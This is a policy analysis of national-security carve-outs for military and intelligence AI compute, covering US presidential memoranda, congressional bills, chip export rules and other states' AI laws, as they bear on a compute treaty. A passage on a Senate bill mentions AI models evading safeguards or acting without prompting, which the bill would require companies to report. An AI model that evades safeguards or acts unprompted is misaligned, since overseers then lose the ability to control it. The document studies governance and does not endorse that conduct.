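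The framework would also be awkward to extend to a foreign government. A treaty needs a threshold that both sides can see, but this one depends on secret tests run by one side's intelligence service. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face review. A published compute screen would move American practice back towards its 2023 approach and closer to something a treaty could use. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, it could obstruct even a modest exchange of test results.

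### NSPM-11 and the control of military AI

Three days after the order, President Trump signed *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11, which rescinded and replaced NSM-25. It applies to the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national-security role, and its main instruction is to adopt AI faster.

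The memorandum sets a preference for commercial and open-source products, but agencies may customise a model or develop one themselves where security or the mission rules those products out. It also called for a roadmap, due in early September 2026, for giving these agencies enough advanced computing, including new high-security AI facilities. The government is therefore planning to have more compute of its own, in the buildings that a treaty inspector would find hardest to enter. A classified annex was due at the same time, so the published text may not be the whole policy.

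#### Who may switch off a military system

Section 2(c) matters most for verification. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes a broader rule, under which "no entity, commercial or otherwise" may disable, degrade or modify such a system without prior approval.

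The likely targets were software suppliers. The memorandum cites "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and the Defense Department had been in open dispute with Anthropic since early 2026 over the company's limits on military use of its models. The text does not mention arms control, but some of the chip devices proposed for verifying a compute treaty could stop a forbidden computation as well as record it. The wording of section 2(c) would be important to anyone proposing to install such a device in a military data centre.

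| Device in a military data centre | NSPM-11's text | The summary's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or power meter outside the machines | No conflict | No conflict |
| Log on the chip that records and reports but cannot interfere | No conflict once the government has approved the installation | The same |
| Lock that stops the chip unless a neutral international agency renews its permission | Probably no conflict, if no company or adversary can work the lock | Barred without prior approval |
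| Lock that a rival state or the chip's maker can work | Barred, perhaps even with approval | Barred without prior approval |

The last row depends on what the phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies to in the memorandum. It may apply to every forbidden act on the list or only to the last, material modification. If it applies to all of them, a president who signs a treaty has given the approval and the provision is satisfied. If it applies only to material modification, a supplier or an adversary may never hold a switch that turns a military system off, even if the government has agreed to it. The summary supports the first reading, but it is a press document, not the directive itself.

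It is also unclear whether the provision covers training. It protects a system that forces "depend on for their missions", and a model still in training is not such a system. A device that worked only during large training runs could therefore comply with the text. But the same chips can train a model one month and run it for soldiers the next, so a commander would want to be sure that a lock meant for training could not fail while soldiers were using the model.

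A monitoring device that only reports does not disable these systems, but section 2(c) separately requires measures to protect their confidentiality and integrity. An agency that disliked monitoring would probably rely on that requirement as much as on the ban on outside control. Its objection would then be about the security of a particular device, which engineers can test and improve, rather than about who is entitled to see the results.

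Legally, these orders and memoranda bind a treaty negotiator only loosely. NSPM-11 is an instruction from the president to his own officials. It applies only where it is consistent with other law, and the president could amend it on the day he signed a treaty. It is more useful as evidence that the national-security agencies want nobody outside the government to be able to stop their AI, and that they are prepared to spend money to ensure this. The memorandum directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of no more than a year. A cloud company that agreed to let a treaty body lock its chips might therefore lose its defence business unless the government had approved first.

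The safest inference for a treaty drafter is that the United States is more likely to accept monitoring by observation in its military data centres than monitoring by control. A remote lock would conflict with a stated presidential policy unless the president changed it. Cameras, power measurements and logs would not, although they raise hard questions of secrecy.

### Oversight inside the executive branch

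NSPM-12, signed on 12 June 2026, gives national security systems their own cybersecurity supervisor by re-establishing the Committee on National Security Systems. Its four members represent the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the NSA. The committee issues directives that the owners of these systems must obey. Civilian cybersecurity standards apply as a minimum unless the committee decides otherwise.

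NSPM-12 also gives the NSA's director, as "National Manager", considerable powers over other agencies' systems:

- Each agency has to keep an inventory of its national security systems, update it every year and make it available to the National Manager.
- Agencies have to report serious security incidents under common standards.
- In an emergency, the National Manager may order an agency to act on a system, including one that a contractor runs for it.
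- The National Manager may examine systems for weaknesses that foreign spies could exploit, but has to advise the owning agency's chief information officer first.

These arrangements resemble parts of a verification regime, with a list, a reporting duty and an examiner from outside the agency that owns the machines. The examiner must give notice but does not need consent. American intelligence agencies are therefore already subject to examination by outsiders. But the examiner belongs to the same government, and the purpose of the examination is to keep foreign governments out.

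The inventory would be of little use as a treaty declaration because it only has to count information systems, and one system can be a single server or a hall of 50,000 chips. A government that wanted to declare its military compute would need a new survey, though it would already know which offices to ask.

NSPM-12 protects intelligence work from its own provisions. It gives no one authority to interfere with the methods of intelligence collection or covert action, and measures that implement it may not impede military or intelligence activities. A president who places these limits on the NSA's examinations will want limits at least as strong in any agreement that gives foreigners access. But the memorandum also lets the National Manager make cybersecurity agreements about national security systems with foreign governments and international organisations. This provision is presumably meant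 for allies, but it leaves some room for diplomacy on the subject.

NSPM-11 provides less oversight of what the AI does than of whether its networks are secure. It forbids national-security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable. EPIC objects that the memorandum has no framework for meeting these commitments comparable to the one that accompanied NSM-25, and that it refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens" although constitutional rights also protect non-citizens in the United States. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), which is more sympathetic to the memorandum, calls its civil-liberties commitments among the clearest in any American AI policy document, but notes that no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting requirement backs them.

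Both criticisms date from the week after the signing and are fair to the text as it stood. NSPM-11 also ordered a further policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, with reporting requirements, and directed its drafters to follow M-25-21 as closely as appropriate. That policy could restore some of the limits EPIC wants back, but for now the earlier published limits have not been replaced.

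The change from NSM-25 to NSPM-11 also bears on how much a treaty partner should rely on domestic rules in place of treaty terms. A new president replaced the 2024 US rules for military AI after twenty months, without a vote in Congress. In 2024, a drafter might have cited those rules as a reason to leave military AI out of a treaty.

### The bills before Congress in autumn 2026

A statute would be harder to reverse than an executive order or memorandum, and several bills would give the federal government mandatory powers over frontier AI. None of the three most relevant bills clearly covers a model that the government trains for its own use.

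The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 18 September, would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the NSA would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In June, Gottheimer had complained that a purely voluntary order "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His bill would make access mandatory, but only for models that are going to be released, so it would not cover a model that an agency trains and keeps on a classified network.

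The Senate bill has a narrower purpose. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want the Defense Department to collect regular reports from companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. The companies would disclose their security measures, who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that training produces), and any case in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to report national-security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The MIRI draft would have governments update their chip registers at the same interval. So some senators consider that frequency manageable for a defence contractor, at least when the reports go to the Pentagon. The department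 would not have to report on models it built in-house.

The FRONTIER Act is the broadest of the three and the only one with a compute threshold. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, to which the House referred it in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a frontier model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations. All such developers would have to publish a report on each new model when they deploy it and tell a new Commerce Department official about serious safety incidents. Larger companies would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10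 billion over three years, would have to give a licensed verification body access to their unredacted records at any time.

A government agency that trains a model for its own use fits this scheme badly. It is doubtful that the Defense Department operates "in commerce" when it does classified work, and the heavier duties depend on revenue, which an agency does not earn in the ordinary sense. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". This exclusion is a purpose test of a kind and the closest thing to a national-security exemption in the bill's definitions. It is wider than the EU's clause because it covers any lawful federal activity, not just defence, but narrower because it removes only one category of risk and leaves the developer's other duties in place.

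Contractors would therefore have a narrower exemption than under the EU's exclusion. A company that trained a model above the threshold and delivered it to the Defense Department would still be an entity in commerce supplying a third party, so it would probably have to publish a report on the model, though it could redact whatever national security required. In the EU, the same company could argue that the Act did not cover any part of the transaction. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, the existence of a contractor's frontier model might be public while most facts about it stayed secret. A confidential declaration to a treaty body would then require only slightly more disclosure. But a model trained by government staff on a government cluster would not appear in any register.

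## United States export and chip rules

No federal rule in force requires anyone to declare a computing cluster inside the United States, but since October 2022 the Commerce Department has controlled who may receive advanced AI chips abroad. These export controls are the closest thing to compute monitoring now in operation. They give American officials data on foreign and private data centres that a compute treaty would also require, and they include an exception for the American government.

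### How a chip licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods. Category 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and category 4A090 covers computers that contain them. BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

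An exporter finds the chip's category, then checks where the chip is going and who will receive it. China belongs to Country Group D:5, a group of countries under an American arms embargo, and advanced chips need a licence to go there. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates a November 2023 rule that also requires a licence if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer is located. If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a licence, identifying the chips, the buyer and the intended use. BIS reviews the application with the Defense, Energy and State Departments, and can refuse it or attach conditions.

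License conditions can cover much of how a buyer runs its business. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China, in the class of Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review. Its terms include a volume cap, customer screening and checks on remote access.

### License Exception GOV

License Exception GOV allows certain shipments without a licence because of who will receive them. eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) gives the text as of June 2026. Its provision for the US government covers every civilian and military department, agency and government-owned corporation, as long as the goods are solely for official use or for a lawful programme with a foreign government. This is essentially a broad owner test, since official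 use by the Agriculture Department qualifies as much as use by the NSA.

Contractors have narrower rights. Their staff qualify while giving administrative, managerial, scientific or technical support inside a government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision. A company may also ship to an American recipient under an agency contract, but only if the agency alone will use the goods. The hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s would fail that condition because its chips serve a defence ministry for half the year and hospitals for the other half. The Defense and Energy Departments can authorise further shipments by written request.

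Another part of GOV covers NATO agencies and "cooperating governments", meaning those in a listed group of countries plus Singapore and Taiwan. It excludes the most sensitive goods, some encryption products and cybersecurity tools. Under the July 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* (2026), only the American part of GOV applies to advanced chips going to most restricted destinations or to companies with Chinese headquarters. An American agency could therefore send H100s to its own office in a restricted country without a licence, while an allied government could not use GOV to send them to its embassy there.

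The records depend on who ships the goods:

- A contractor shipping on an agency's behalf files an electronic export record that cites GOV.
- For a joint programme with a foreign government, the exporter needs written authorisation listing the goods, the end users and any restrictions.
- Government equipment that a contractor takes abroad carries a statement identifying the agency that owns it and an official to contact.

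The section does not require a matching filing from an agency that ships chips itself, and it does not require anyone to send these records to Congress or another government.

GOV also matters only when chips leave the country. A cluster that the NSA buys and runs in Maryland needs no export licence, and therefore no exception. The clause is good evidence of how Washington treats its own compute abroad, but not of how it treats military data centres at home, which is a much larger question.

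The section contains one useful precedent for treaty drafters, which is that it lets exporters send equipment to the IAEA for nuclear safeguards. It also lets foreign inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which polices the Chemical Weapons Convention, learn controlled technology by looking at American equipment, provided that business secrets stay protected. A compute treaty would need a similar provision, because under the July text an international body would need a licence to take its own H100s into China to re-run declared training jobs.

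### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have extended licence requirements worldwide for exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS reasoned that every export raised the risk of theft or diversion, even one to an ally with strong controls of its own. Officials were to judge applications by the destination, the amount of compute or the model's performance, and the security measures the recipient accepted.

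Exceptions softened the rule considerably. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarises the result as free access for 18 allies, caps for about 120 other countries, and no access for adversaries such as China and Russia. Orders of up to 1,700 chips did not need a licence. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) gives the corresponding limit as 26.9 million TPP a year.

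According to the legal news service JD Supra, even buyers in allied countries had to certify in some transactions that they would not pass chips on outside the favoured group or rent out computing time there. For orders above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment. A French company buying the hypothetical cluster would have exceeded that threshold.

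Large operators could instead seek approval as "validated end users", under a programme that BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* had opened to data centres in October 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that once an operator meets strict physical and cyber-security requirements, its suppliers no longer need a licence for each order. Applicants also agree to on-site reviews by American officials. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the Diffusion Rule split the programme into two tracks. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could obtain one approval for sites in many countries, while companies from elsewhere, except China and other embargoed countries, could obtain approvals that each covered a single country.

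The rule treated governments differently. American agencies could still use License Exception GOV. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the exception for chip manufacturing excluded private companies acting for an entity that a foreign government wholly owned or controlled.

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found a year later that the non-enforcement policy was also a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026. The rule shows what one administration was prepared to demand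 of foreign data centres, but there is almost no evidence of whether those centres would have complied.

### The rules of November 2026

The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026. They target a gap in ordinary licensing that lets a Chinese company rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work between two connected sites. It also applies if the operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

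Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. Running at half speed, they would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 began at about 100,000 H100s in one American data centre, over 130 times as many. The new limit counts only the compute supplied to certain customers, while the order's threshold counted a whole site. An operator who wants to stay below the new limit has to know how much computing each customer receives and where that customer's parent company is based. Inspectors under a compute treaty would want the same records.

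The rule restores earlier licence requirements for chips going to several groups of countries and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. In those five, exporters can ship chips to qualifying American-headquartered companies without a licence, but only if they report the transaction.

### Chips that report their location

An export licence records where a chip is supposed to go, but a smuggler can move it afterwards. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require continuing checks on exported chips. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A version offered for the House defence bill in June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), allows Commerce a year to do so.

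Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could accept periodic on-site audits, statements from a reliable company that every chip is accounted for, or signals between the chip and a trusted server. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or any location device that needs physical changes to the hardware.

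Industry accounts differ on whether this would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster that tracking is feasible, though never in writing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an operator could move chips before the auditors arrive. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) listed the Act among the measures expected to be added to the Senate defence bill. Congress was still negotiating in mid-November, with a final text expected in December.

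Huizenga's text would not require the feature on chips inside the United States, whoever owns them, including the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. Whether it would require the feature on those agencies' chips abroad is less clear. The text covers any listed chip exported to a foreign country, with no exception for American agencies, so on a plain reading it would cover a Pentagon server at an overseas base.

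Commerce would have two ways to ease the requirements for the Pentagon. It could vary the required mechanism "by geographical region and by party", and accept a statement from the operator in place of a signal from the chip. Or it could waive the requirements, but the conditions for a waiver concern competition from foreign chips as well as national security, and Congress would receive 30 days' notice. The first looks easier. NSPM-11 forbids giving an outsider control over a military system. A location signal would not do that by itself, but a commander might still object to hardware that reveals its location.

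### The June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department extended export licensing from chips to finished models. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that a particular export needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to obtain a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

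The letter covered the models, including their weights, although no enforced category on the control list covered them. The likely category was the Diffusion Rule's category for weights, but Commerce probably did not rely on it, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

Government users appear to have lost access at first. The restriction concerned foreign nationals, so it did not bar American officials from using the models. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. None of the published extracts from the letter exempts federal agencies.

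But they were among the first to regain access. A second letter, on 26 June, lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved entities and their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. Reddie (2026) says in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that this gave access to major American firms and government agencies. Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

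The head of BIS later told a House committee that the controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore restrict a private model within a day, without a formal process in which the Defense Department might have defended its own access. An agency that trained its own model could share it with an ally under GOV if a lawful programme provided for that.

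### What the United States requires and what it discloses

The table compares the data that American export rules require, or would require under the pending bill, with what those rules require the government to tell anyone outside the executive branch about its own clusters.

| Data | Foreign or private clusters | The government's own clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Destination of licensed chips; continuing checks abroad if the Chip Security Act passes | Not disclosed |
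| Number of chips | Quantity in each licence application | Not disclosed |
| Users | Buyer and end use; foreign operators must track large Chinese customers | Not disclosed |
| Security measures | Required in advance of validated foreign data centres | Not disclosed |
| Site visits | Validated data centres accept American reviewers; the pending bill allows audits | No outside inspection of compute |
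| Training runs | No general duty to report them | Not disclosed |
| Finished models | Licence for foreign access, in Anthropic's case for 18 days | No equivalent |

The information the government publishes about its AI covers how the AI is used. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) directs agencies to report their AI use cases and to list each high-impact one individually. Congressional committees can ask for more in classified hearings, but none of these rules entitles them to a count of chips.

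Foreign operators accept the American terms because they want the chips. The United States would gain nothing under its export rules by publishing the same data about itself, so the empty column is weak evidence of what it would refuse to disclose in exchange for information about Chinese clusters. The empty column does point to a practical problem, because export records cover chips that leave the country, and the Commerce Department may soon know more about a data centre in Malaysia than about one in Virginia.

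## The clauses of other states

South Korea and Vietnam have defence exclusions in their AI laws, Brazil has one in a bill, and Canada had one in a bill that lapsed. Japan's AI law has none, Britain has no general AI law, and China leaves military rules to its military leadership. Several of the clauses resemble the EU's purpose test, partly because legislators read each other's laws. In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT explained the country's exemption and noted that the EU's Act has one too. The similar clauses are therefore weaker evidence of what each government wants than their number suggests.

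### Vietnam and Brazil

Vietnam's law has the plainest purpose test. In the government portal's English text, Article 1 of the National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excludes AI activities "dedicated solely to national defense, security, and cipher purposes". Another English version uses "exclusively", which means the same thing. "Cipher" refers to the state's cryptographic service, which protects official communications. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

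Vietnam's exemption applies to "activities", which Article 1 uses for research, development, provision, deployment and use. The word matters for compute because it leaves little doubt that training a model only for the army is outside the law, while a training run that also produces a commercial chatbot is inside it. The EU excludes AI systems that someone markets, deploys or uses, so lawyers can argue about whether the exclusion covers a contractor's training run.

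VietNamNet's *New AI law marks turning point for Vietnam's digital economy* gives the sensitivity of the work as the reason for the exclusion. Article 1 does not specify who decides whether an activity qualifies, and it sets no alternative rules for excluded activities. Việt Nam News' *AI Law provides unified legal framework for AI deployment in Việt Nam* reports that the law's new AI development fund will pay for AI that serves national defence and security as well as the economy. Military projects can apparently receive this public money without being subject to the law's duties. The law sorts systems by their risk of harm, so none of those duties depends on the size of a training run.

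Brazil's bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, has a narrower exclusion, covering only systems "developed and used solely and exclusively" for national defence. The exclusion does not mention national security, so on the face of the text an intelligence service would have to comply. It also would not cover an army's use of an ordinary commercial chatbot, because the chatbot was not developed solely for defence. The EU exclusion would cover that use, because it applies to military use "with or without modification".

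The Senate's text has no compute threshold either. It exempts providers that only supply infrastructure for storing and moving data, whoever their customers are. This exemption is unrelated to security, but a treaty that copied it could exclude some of the companies that know most about where the machines are.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 4(2), as paraphrased by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, excludes AI "developed or used solely for national defense or security purposes" and leaves a presidential decree to specify which AI qualifies. The Korean text joins "developed" and "used" with a dot that can mean "and" or "or". If it means "and", the clause is as narrow as Brazil's, and the Act still covers a commercial model that the military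 uses.

The Act would otherwise apply to a good deal of government work. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by the American research centre CSET, defines "high-impact AI" to include systems that public bodies use for decisions affecting the public and systems that analyse biometric data in criminal investigations. The Act therefore covers a police force that matches faces to find a suspect, but it may not cover an intelligence service that does the same for national security.

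South Korea is also the only state in this group whose law bases duties on training compute. Developers of systems above a threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks, and the science ministry can demand documents or investigate if it suspects a violation. The draft decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, and cited American practice.

If a company trained a model of that size solely for the defence ministry, the exemption would probably remove the duty entirely. The Act defines "artificial intelligence" separately from "AI system", and Article 4(2) uses the broader term, so the company would not face the EU's uncertainty over whether a bare model is excluded. The exemption would relieve the company of only a modest burden. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $21,000, and the ministry promised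 not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act also does not create a register of clusters. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's official table of contents (2026) lists data centres under the development of the industry, not in the chapter on trustworthiness.

#### Who asked for the exemption, and who fills the gap

A parliamentary committee added the exemption late, while merging 19 bills, and the National Intelligence Service had requested it, according to Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, a report by two Korean digital-rights groups. They had campaigned against the Act's weak safeguards and cite no document for the claim about the intelligence service, so that claim is plausible but not established.

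In the judiciary committee on 17 December 2024, opposition member Kim Yong-min objected to leaving the definition to the president. President Yoon had declared martial law two weeks earlier, and Kim asked whether the clause could exempt a system like the one that had tracked lawmakers' locations that night. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* quotes Kim as saying that definition by decree "means broadly excluding everything". Science minister Yoo Sang-im replied that parliament could pass a separate law on defence if necessary.

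Kim's complaint goes further than the text supports. The decree can exempt only AI that is used solely for defence or security, so a court could strike down a decree that exempted a tax office. But the government still decides what counts as a security task, and Kim was right that parliament voted without knowing which tasks would count. Article 2 of the November 2025 draft decree listed the exempt tasks. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* notes that the version signed on 21 January 2026, a day before the Act took effect, omitted some provisions announced at the drafting stage. The draft is therefore not reliable evidence of the final scope.

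The separate defence law has been slow to appear. On 27 January 2026, 33 members of the two largest parties introduced a bill for one, saying there was no legal basis for systematically regulating the development, operation and safety of defence AI (MLex, *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea*, 2026). In September the defence ministry said it was pursuing a defence AI law along with its own "sovereign AI", data and infrastructure (오, *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*, 2026).

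*AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the National AI Strategy Committee again decided on 6 November to pursue separate legislation. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026) lists defence and security among the areas where the law has a gap. South Korea has therefore had an exemption and a promise of separate legislation for nearly two years. The pending law is still worth watching because, if parliament writes safety rules for military AI, it will have to decide who holds the records.

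### Canada and Italy

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have exempted agencies by name, but it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Section 3 excluded all federal government institutions. It also excluded any product, service or activity "under the direction or control of" the Minister of National Defence, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, or the head of the Communications Security Establishment, which intercepts foreign signals and protects government networks. Cabinet could have added the heads of other federal or provincial agencies by regulation.

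The phrase "direction or control" makes this owner test depend on who gives the orders rather than who holds title to the machines. If a company leased its cluster to the defence ministry from January to June and the ministry directed the training, the work would be exempt for those months. If the company then served hospitals from July, the Act would apply again. A purpose test would give the same results, but here an inspector could read the contract to see who was in charge without learning what the model was for. The weakness is cabinet's power to extend the list, which in a treaty would cause the same trouble as the American definition of a national security system.

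Italy's Law 132 of September 2025, which is in force and supplements the EU's Act, exempts listed agencies only when they act for stated purposes. It excludes the work of the intelligence services for national security, of the armed forces for defence, of the national cybersecurity agency in protecting national security, and of the police against certain security-related crimes. An army hospital's scheduling software would therefore not qualify. The exempt bodies must still respect constitutional rights, and the law provides for further regulations on how they apply its principles, but it leaves enforcement to the state itself.

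### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no defence exemption, and its basic principles describe AI as important for national security. The Act creates very little oversight, so the lack of an exemption does not show that Japan accepts civilian oversight of military AI. Under the Act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate misuse and give advice, but there are no penalties. Every cabinet minister, including the defence minister, sits on the headquarters that directs AI policy.

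Japan's substantive rules for AI in weapons come from the Defence Ministry, whose acquisition agency published guidelines in June 2025 for using AI responsibly in developing equipment. The guidelines sort projects by risk and require legal and technical review of the riskier ones. The ministry both writes these rules and reviews its own projects under them. Neither the guidelines nor the Act requires anyone to count chips or report training runs.

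The United Kingdom regulates AI through existing laws and regulators. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence issued its own directive, JSP 936, which makes named officials responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests companies' frontier models by agreement, and no statute entitles it to test the armed forces' models.

British data-protection law gives a better idea of how a British AI statute might treat the security services. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets the intelligence services disregard many of its provisions where national security requires it. A certificate signed by a minister is "conclusive evidence" that the exemption was required. Someone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which may quash the certificate if the minister lacked reasonable grounds. No other provision in these countries comes as close to a self-judging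 clause, but a court can still review the certificate. A compute treaty might provide no tribunal, and the minister's decision would then be final.

### China

China has no general AI law. Its most important rules on AI models, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China.

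The Interim Measures apply only to generative AI services offered to the domestic public. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without providing such a service. It does not mention the People's Liberation Army (PLA), but the exclusion still covers a model that the PLA trains and keeps on its own network, just as it covers a bank's internal assistant.

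That exclusion probably came from worries about industry, not defence. The April 2023 draft regulated the development and use of generative AI products and services, and Chinese companies and academics complained that it would burden research. The final text was considerably milder and made the exclusion explicit. Article 2 does not prove that the PLA refused civilian oversight, since the regulators were never trying to supervise it.

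#### Who makes the military's rules

The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands China's armed forces and makes their rules. The Data Security Law of 2021 has the Commission draw up measures to protect military data, based on that law. The Cybersecurity Law also leaves the protection of military networks to the Commission, but does not require the Commission's rules to follow the civilian ones. The Commission can issue regulations for the armed forces generally under China's Legislation Law, and it publishes few of them.

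These provisions assign authority more than they grant an exemption. A body other than the Cyberspace Administration writes and enforces the rules for military networks in China. Whether the provisions apply depends on the type of data or network, which the two laws do not define. The secrecy laws matter more for private contractors, because a company needs official approval to do classified military work and approved companies face separate inspections.

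A promise by China's civilian ministries would therefore not be enough to open a PLA cluster to inspectors. The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties, but the Central Military Commission is a separate organ of state and does not report to it. Inspections would need an order from the Commission as well as a signature from the diplomats. Xi leads both the Party and the Commission, so he could approve them, but officials below him could not do so on their own. An American negotiator would want to know early whether anyone from the Chinese military was taking part in the talks.

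#### Civilian compute and the export list

In May 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan to connect the country's public computing resources, using common standards and identifiers so that customers can find and rent capacity in any region. It aims to complete the basic network by 2028. The plan's purpose is commercial, but a ministry that gave data centres identifiers and tracked their capacity would have much of the information a treaty declaration requires. Because the plan covers public computing, it presumably excludes PLA clusters.

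China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, all state-controlled, are among China's largest data-centre operators. If a treaty exempted compute "owned by the state", China could claim the exemption for machines that serve schools and shopping sites, while the United States would have to declare Amazon's. An exemption based on ownership would have to name the armed forces and intelligence services specifically, and would also have to address the clusters they rent.

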